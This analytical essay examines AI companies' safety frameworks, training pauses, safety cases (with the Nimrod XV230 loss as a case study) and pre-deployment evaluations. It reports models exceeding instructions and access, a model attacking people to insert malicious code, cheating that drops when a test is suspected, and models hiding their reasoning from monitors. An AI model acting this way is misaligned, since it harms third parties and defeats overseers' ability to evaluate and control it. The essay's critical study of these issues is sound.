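It is uncertain whether the threshold caused the pause. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios its framework required it to slow Astra's development. But the attack on Hugging Face had become public only weeks before, and OpenAI also cited it as a reason, so the attack alone might have been enough to cause the pause.

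The second pause also followed an incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates this pause from 20 September and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The company has since run its frontier training without live internet access.

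Both pauses show that OpenAI will stop expensive work after something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a test result alone, although its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests it would.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That is hard to accept without more evidence, because Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy left the choice open by confirming that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could have done without the policy.

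### What the other frameworks promise

SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, and most did not specify a level of capability at which they would stop development.

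Companies have revised their safety frameworks in different directions. Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and paid more attention to models that might resist human control. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The final version set a numerical limit on lying, which makes it easier to check than most frameworks, but a model could pass while lying in almost half the cases on a standard honesty test.

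SaferAI's scores measure what companies have written, so a company could raise its score without changing how it works. A study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct. They used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders cannot verify whether those 11 kept the promise, because some may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

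### Telling revision from decay

When judging a change to a framework, it helps to ask whether the company made the change before reaching the relevant limit, whether it published its reasons, whether it replaced the protection it removed, and whether anyone who would not benefit from the change approved it.

| | Longer test interval (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the limit was reached? | No, after a missed deadline | Yes, but only just for the AI research threshold |
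| Reasons published? | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| Protection replaced? | Partly, by better-prepared tests | Partly, by reports and non-binding goals |
| Independent approval? | None from outside the company's own governance | None from outside the company's own governance |

The question about replacement matters most, because a company can time a change well and explain it clearly but still end up with a weaker review. Bad timing doesn't necessarily mean weaker safeguards, either. OpenAI began rewriting its framework later than it had promised, only after Astra had approached the Critical threshold, but it added monitoring and security in the meantime.

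The longer interval probably did little harm by itself. Anthropic had a genuine reason for it and began to track the gaps in its testing systematically. The change is more troubling as part of a series in which Anthropic loosened requirements around the time they became difficult to meet. In May 2025, the same month it first put its ASL-3 security standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who turn against the company. In February 2026, it removed the lower AI research threshold when its models were close to reaching it.

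Version 3.0 is therefore partly a justified revision and partly decay. Anthropic was right to stop promising security it could not achieve alone, and it did not lower any safeguard already in place. But it gave up its commitment to stop by default, and so far the replacements mostly require it to describe the risk. The revision would look better if a Risk Report led Anthropic to delay or change a release it had wanted to make.

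OpenAI's rewrite may add a check that its 2025 text lacked. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. By November it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before release.

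## Arguing for a conclusion already reached: safety cases

OpenAI borrowed the safety case from industries that have used it for decades. Britain has required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965, and extended the requirement to offshore oil after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators had usually written detailed rules after each accident, but they could not keep up with new technology. A safety case regime makes operators explain why their plant is safe, because they know the plant best. But operators also want permission to run the plant, so they know before they start that their explanation must conclude it is safe.

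### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, follows the safety engineer Tim Kelly in dividing a safety case into three elements. A *claim* is a statement that has to be true for the system to be safe. *Evidence* is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results, calculations and maintenance records. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and Kelly found that writers often neglect it. A broad top-level claim usually depends on several narrower ones, each with its own argument and evidence. The case holds only for a particular use in a particular environment.

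Suppose a ferry company wants to carry electric cars on a one-hour crossing. The top claim in its safety case is that a battery fire on board is very unlikely to kill anyone. The table lists three supporting claims, each with a mistake the writer might make if they already believe the ferry is safe.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew would notice a fire within two minutes | Smoke quickly reaches a detector from any parking space | A smoke test on the car deck | The deck was empty during the test, and tall vans block smoke |
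| Water sprays would contain the fire until the ferry docked | The sprays contained a test fire for 90 minutes | The manufacturer's report | The test battery was smaller than those in new cars |
| No passengers would be on the car deck | The crew lock the doors on departure | The written procedure | The crew leave one door open so that people can visit their dogs |

A missing claim is harder to spot than a badly supported one. If nobody thinks of toxic smoke entering the passenger lounge through the ventilation, the table will have no row for it, and a reviewer who checks every row will find nothing wrong.

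Small doubts also add up. If the top claim needs all three supporting claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 86%. With 20 such claims it is 36%, yet a writer who checks them one at a time could honestly describe each as well supported.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, described the accident in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar, but they could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the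 first warning.

Fuel had reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The manufacturer had installed the pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Most probably, fuel overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in near the pipe. The Military Aviation Authority thinks it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed, so an inspector looking for broken parts might have found nothing. The danger came from how working parts interacted, which a safety case should examine.

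BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, began the aircraft's safety case in 2001. New regulations made such cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished the work in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000.

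Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces that summary. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open, with work still to do, and 30% without a risk classification. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups.

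The authors also made statements that were simply false.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections of pipe had none |
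| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require about 3,400 aircraft to stay in the air all year. The rate may have been meant to apply to each coupling separately. Even then, if each aircraft had 100 couplings, 34 aircraft would have to fly all year without landing.

People who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected these statements. But operators at the RAF's Kinloss base did not know the original safety case existed, and the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

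### Why three organisations missed it

The people who wrote and checked the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already knew. As with the space shuttle, a long record of flights was weak evidence about a rare hazard. In November 2004, while the work was still under way, part of the hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought they should have treated this as a warning.

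Each organisation then made it easier for the others to stop checking. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, and it signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting and later signed off without reading any of the reports. The project team then rated H73 as "Tolerable".

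This looked like three layers of protection. Three independent readers who each noticed a serious fault half the time would together catch 87.5% of such faults. A signature from someone who hasn't read the document adds nothing to that figure, but it may reassure the next person to sign.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is convincing because hazard H73 was already on the list, even though investigators can easily overestimate how obvious a danger was before an accident. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in its work, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

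The safety case was a formality from the start rather than decaying into one, but the organisation around it did get worse. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry went through years of cuts and reorganisation, with a target of reducing certain costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that safety was no longer the top priority.

### From Safety Cases to Risk Cases

Haddon-Cave thought the problem extended well beyond one aircraft. The military's safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety". Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices. These documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process instead of whether the argument was sound. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a similar "Paperwork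 Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. He wanted safety cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" meant that the people responsible for an aircraft should write its case themselves. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases". The name was supposed to make writers look for what could go wrong instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe.

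*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the new name, "risk cases", and the military's manual still defines a safety case as a compelling case that a system is safe. Other remedies lasted longer. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, counts the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who operate the aircraft, among the review's most significant outcomes. Its manual offers no template, so that writers can't fill one in without thinking.

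The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were too often stores of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claims. Spending more is not an obvious solution. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million, more than seven times the cost of the original.

### Leveson's objection and Wilkinson's reply

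Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format itself is the problem. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. In her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always construct such an argument and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. Someone who sets out to prove safety tends to notice supporting evidence and interpret doubtful results favourably. This is *confirmation bias*, and it can affect even an honest writer. Leveson proposes that regulators stop certifying systems on the basis of arguments for safety.

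She prefers that regulators require developers to follow a set process. In a 2014 message to a mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that such a process avoids confirmation bias because nobody has to choose which information to give the regulator. This is too optimistic, since staff using the surgical checklist, which is also a set process, recorded steps they had not performed. A required hazard analysis can also become a formality if engineers stop looking once they have enough hazards to fill the form.

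Peter Wilkinson replied to the 2011 paper in a review with the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He had helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime in the 1990s and later designed Australia's offshore regulator. Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, but argues that this is why both countries have a regulator rigorously challenge each case. He thinks Leveson overlooks the regulator's role and relies too heavily on Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed example of a safety case. He also objects that detailed rules don't prove safety either, because they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe.

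Wilkinson is right that Nimrod alone cannot discredit safety cases. Leveson states in her slides that the Nimrod investigation mainly blamed the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave blamed poor design, bad management and a badly made case, and thought a good one would have saved the crew. Still, the Nimrod project had an independent adviser whose job was to challenge the work. Wilkinson's remedy depends on reviewers having the skill, time and independence to find faults. Kelly considers the ability to review a safety case as important as the ability to write one, and more often overlooked.

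### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody knows with much confidence whether safety cases improve safety. The best evidence Wilkinson offers is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that offshore safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, and people can mistakenly believe that a demanding exercise made them safer.

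Leveson claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson points out that she gave no source. Even accurate rates would not settle whether safety cases work, because offshore work is dangerous and dangerous industries are more likely to adopt safety cases.

Comparing an industry before and after it adopted safety cases is also difficult, because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, and then introduces safety cases that have no effect. The expected number of disasters over the next 20 years is two, but there is a 41% chance of one or none. Managers could then report that disasters had at least halved. Minor injuries are more frequent, but Wilkinson warns that they do not track the risk of a major accident.

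Sujan and colleagues (2016) report the same lack of evidence on how well safety cases work as a regulatory tool. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, but reply that researchers have not shown that most other safety activities work either. This is a fair answer to anyone who would replace safety cases with an equally untested method, but a weaker one to someone deciding how far to trust a safety case.

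### Safety cases for AI

Researchers began proposing safety cases for advanced AI systems in about 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, presented them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough for a given deployment. Clymer and colleagues made a similar proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute took up the subject that year, and its researchers have since written example cases and templates.

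One template was for an *inability argument*, a case that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, here through cyberattacks. That was a natural start for the models of 2024, but it will not work for a model like Astra, which OpenAI classified in 2026 as having Critical cyber capability. The developer of such a model must instead argue that safeguards will contain its dangerous ability, even when people, and sometimes models, try to defeat them.

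Feakins and colleagues argue that research on AI safety cases borrowed the name without enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case early in a system's design, revise it until the system goes out of service and use it to change the design. The AI versions mostly explain why an already finished model is safe to release. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They worry that AI safety cases could become another form of paper safety. In one template, they found evidence attached directly to a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

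The complaint about timing is persuasive, because a safety case due only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests.

The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers know what each part of an engine is for, whereas AI developers train a model and then have to find out what it can do. Developers can take precautions earlier, such as removing material about biological weapons from the training data, but they still need tests to find out whether those precautions worked. An AI safety case will therefore have to rely more on tests than an aircraft's does. Aviation's older tradition does not guarantee good results either, since it produced the Nimrod's flawed safety case.

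### Looking for evidence against a claim

Confirmation bias does less damage if the people writing a safety case have to look for reasons they might be wrong. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for confidence that further information would not overturn. They check a case's logic, estimate probabilities, debate objections and assess the remaining risks. In the ferry example, a critic might object that tall vans would block the smoke. The company could repeat the test with a full deck, install more detectors or record the problem as a remaining risk. If the objection and the answer both stay on file, later reviewers can judge them.

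Evidence is most useful when it would probably have looked different if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer thinks a system has an even chance of being safe. If a safe system would pass an easy test 95% of the time and an unsafe one would pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe only to 54%. If a safe system would also pass a harder test 95% of the time, but an unsafe one would pass it only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 83%. One pass on the hard test provides as much evidence as about nine independent passes on easy tests. A writer who wanted to finish quickly, or to impress readers with a long report, would choose the easy tests.

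Leveson's own method, STPA, starts with the ways a system could behave unsafely and looks for circumstances that could cause them. She reports that when analysts applied it to a new missile defence system, they found so many ways an accidental launch could happen that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, as probably happened on XV230. Leveson is reporting the success of a method she invented, but a six-month delay is good evidence that the analysis affected a decision.

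These methods help only with dangers that somebody thinks to examine. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), written by outside specialists who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, lists addressing the wrong risks as one of three main ways AI assurance could fail, along with using inadequate techniques and explaining the results badly to the public.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

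OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. This largely answers the objection about timing, because the company has to make its case while it can still change the training. But a company that has already spent heavily on a run will not want to conclude that it should stop. Kelly warns of the "apologetic safety case", in which engineers who can no longer afford to change a design explain why its faults are acceptable. A company could end up making the same kind of argument for continuing a half-finished training run.

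In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its required "affirmative case" and introduced Risk Reports. These are closer to what Haddon-Cave wanted from a Risk Case, and their writers have less reason to defend a fixed conclusion.

However, Anthropic also gave up a burden of proof in the exchange. The military's manual compares a safety case to a criminal trial in which nobody presumes the system innocent and its defenders have to prove it safe. The affirmative case put a similar burden on Anthropic. A Risk Report can accurately describe a serious danger without obliging anyone to act on it.

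| Nimrod's fault | OpenAI's safety cases | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Work began decades after the design | Mostly addressed, if due before training continues | Partly addressed by reports every three to six months |
| Authors lacked knowledge of daily use | Addressed only if the staff who run the training contribute | Mostly addressed, since Anthropic's own experts draft them |
| Authors assumed safety | Not addressed by the format | Partly addressed by assessing risk instead of arguing for safety |
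| Checkers signed without reading | Depends on the reviewers | Partly addressed by publication and some external review |
| Serious hazards stayed open | Depends on rules OpenAI was still writing in September | Not addressed unless a report can stop a release |

Both designs work best against the first two faults, which concern who writes the document and when. The last two did more damage on the Nimrod, because BAE Systems had already identified the hazard that probably killed the crew. A rule against approving any system with a potentially catastrophic hazard still open or unclassified would have stopped the handover in 2004, and applying it would only have required reading the list of hazards. But the rule would not have stopped the project team from later closing H73 by calling it "Tolerable", so someone independent would also have to check the reasons for closing each serious hazard.

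## Too little time and outgrown tests: pre-deployment evaluations

The evaluations that an AI safety case depends on can weaken because people put less work into them. Even if effort stays the same, they can weaken because models change so much that the same result no longer means what it used to. More time and staff would solve the first problem but only part of the second.

### From a threshold to a release decision

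Evaluators start from a capability threshold and choose tasks that should be very hard for a model below it. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it wanted to know whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Thirty-two participants worked with the model on two substitute tasks that seemed harmless, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other involving rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Twenty-seven participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new. Anthropic concluded that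 the model fell short of the threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed.

Evaluators also have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call *elicitation*. A model that solves a task in 10% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. A test that allows one attempt would therefore make it look much weaker than it would be in the hands of a patient attacker. Testers also give the model tools and time to reason. They may use a version with less safety training, because a refusal reveals nothing about ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes using such a version to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. (A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.)

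Staff then write up the results. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two internal documents, one on whether the model has crossed a threshold and one on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reads both before advising OpenAI's leadership.

Some system cards include an outside assessment. METR drafted one for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) discloses this arrangement and reports that the work was unpaid. METR's right of approval prevents Anthropic from attributing claims to METR that it doesn't accept, but an assessor who wants access to the next model may still agree to softer wording.

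### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that they found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

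The reply has some merit. OpenAI's revised framework, published the same month, said the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. It also kept slower "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated tests measured the right things. But automation saves time mainly when testers already know what to look for. The GPT-4 tester was describing abilities that nobody had found in the first two months, and running the existing tests faster might have missed them too.

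That spring, companies also released models without first publishing safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. That explanation is weak, since Google had opened the model to all users of its Gemini app within days. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. This is more reasonable for a modest upgrade, but it leaves the company to decide which models are important enough to need a document. When a document is late, nobody outside the company can question the tests before people start using the model, even if the tests themselves were done on time.

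Publication looks more timely for the 2026 releases with available dates. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards two days before releasing the model, and METR quoted Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 on release day.

Outside testers still had little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, so Anthropic had time to act on them. These figures cover only one tester and one company, and do not include the time Anthropic's own staff had, so they cannot show whether the problem reported in 2025 got better or worse.

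### How many releases a team can review

Anthropic released new models on 9 June, 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026, at intervals of about 12, three and seven weeks. The table uses these intervals, but the rest of the example is invented. Suppose a team of ten needs 80 person-weeks for a full evaluation: 50 for standard tests and 30 for open-ended exploration, in which experts look for abilities that no test covers. The team does the standard tests first because the report must include their results.

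| Weeks since last release | Person-weeks available | Standard tests done | Exploration done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 30 |
| 7 | 70 | 50 of 50 | 20 of 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 of 50 | 0 of 30 |

The team cannot use the 40 spare person-weeks in the long interval to test the next model, because that model does not exist yet. With 220 person-weeks for 240 person-weeks of work over the three intervals, the team looks only slightly understaffed, but one of the three models gets no exploration at all.

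Suppose automation cuts the standard tests to 10 person-weeks. Even in three weeks, the team could then finish them and do two-thirds of the exploration. That supports OpenAI's defence, as long as evaluators keep the time they save. If managers respond by allowing one week instead of three, the standard tests take all 10 available person-weeks and again leave no time for exploration, though the published table of results looks complete.

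A company can also review only what has changed. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research, and Mythos 5.1 was only three weeks old, so a lighter review of that ability would have been sensible. This becomes dangerous when repeated. If each model is 15% more capable than the last, five steps double the ability, even though each comparison looks reassuring. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Anthropic's biology results, which rise modestly with each model. An occasional full evaluation against a fixed standard would detect the accumulated change.

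### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR could not use the results to put an upper limit on the model's ability. To set a limit from tests alone, METR would have had to develop more hard tasks.

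METR still found weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Three months later, METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on such sources. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member, and METR used its own tests as supporting evidence. This approach was probably the best use of ten days. But as outside tests become less able to set a limit, even a reviewer who is as careful as before depends more on evidence chosen by the company under review.

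Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its own tests in February 2026, when it struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its old AI research threshold and added a sabotage report. Such a report can remain useful when nobody knows exactly how capable a model is, because it can also cover whether the model is inclined to cause harm and whether anyone would notice. Anthropic had promised these reports when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, so to its credit it had seen the problem coming.

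The higher threshold that Anthropic kept, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, depends less on tests of the model. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. No model can outgrow this measure, and it concerns what people actually worry about. But because it measures past acceleration, it can warn people only after the acceleration has happened.

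The measure is also open to dispute. In November METR published a separate study, based on much more internal information than its assessments of individual models. According to Mowshowitz, the study estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. Anthropic can answer that its policy refers to overall progress in AI capabilities. It clarified in April that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough, and METR's figure may be closer to a measure of productivity. But the estimate is so near the threshold, and its range extends so far above it, that the result depends largely on the definition, which Anthropic both wrote and applies.

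Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then relies on intuition, without stating what result would have triggered stricter safeguards. He thinks this approach usually leads to good decisions. A stated threshold would be harder to move later, though it would be of little use on a test that every new model passes.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators who test a model's behaviour need it to act as it would in real use. That is less certain if the model can tell that it is in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

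The figure shows that the model almost always suspected it was being tested. It does not show whether the model was sure, whether the suspicion changed its behavior, or how often it has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If a model always suspects it is being tested, that suspicion might lead it to behave well in ordinary work too.

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 20% of opportunities when it does not suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators will see it misbehave in about 1.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 30% of real work, it will misbehave there about 14% of the time, eight times as often. If suspicion did not change its behaviour, the evaluation result would be accurate even at the 96% rate.

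Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that difference. An investigator examines records of automated audits with tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The critic cheema (2026) sets out the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

| Model | Audit records in which suspicion influenced a choice |
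|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This is a rare repeated measurement of a review's validity, and it shows validity declining. The scores do not show whether suspicion made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema argues that readers who know only that the tests are somewhat unreliable cannot tell how much to adjust their confidence in the results.

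That matters for interpreting Mythos 5.2's good scores. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but acknowledged that the model's suspicion made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Better training probably explains at least some of the fall from 39%, since suspicion grew gradually in the audits while misbehaviour in the sandbox fell by more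 than nine-tenths. However, the models' suspicion in the audits may not reflect their suspicion in the sandbox.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) measured the effect more directly by giving models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is relevant to Mythos too. On an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway. The main result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Any company could repeat the experiment on a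 larger scale, which would supply much of what cheema finds missing.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project by attacking people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. This is sound advice, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a test may do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less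 weight when the model suspects a test, since it may not continue once the model thinks the situation is real.

Future figures on suspicion will also be hard to interpret. Evaluators often learn what a model suspects from its written reasoning, and the AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If models write down less of their reasoning, the 96% could fall even if the tests are no more convincing.

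### Models at work before their release

A thorough, valid review can still come too late if it is due only at public release. Companies' staff often use a model for weeks or months before then, and it can do harm during that time, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outsiders completed their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said that outside tests for scheming, cyber-offence and the model's awareness of its own situation came before it.

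Internal use may even be the more dangerous stage for some risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that a catastrophe caused by certain forms of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. Inside the company, models may work on the code and security systems that are supposed to contain them. The report covers an unreleased model and describes how Anthropic reviews a new model before its staff start using it.

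Staff use can also reveal faults that the tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, they saw failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI responded well, and keeping the first group small presumably limited the damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low" because companies had disclosed incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

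If a strict review applies only to public releases, a company can avoid it by never releasing the model. This became a practical question in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some people wanted to stop training new ones. The story draws on more than two dozen unnamed people, so it is good evidence of widespread worry but doesn't show what share of staff agree. Some also said that advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for their monitors, which would weaken a review at any stage.

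Anthropic replied to Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. A spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

OpenAI had described its new requirements six days earlier in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one review before staff use and another before release, and each stage also has its own main protection.

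| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
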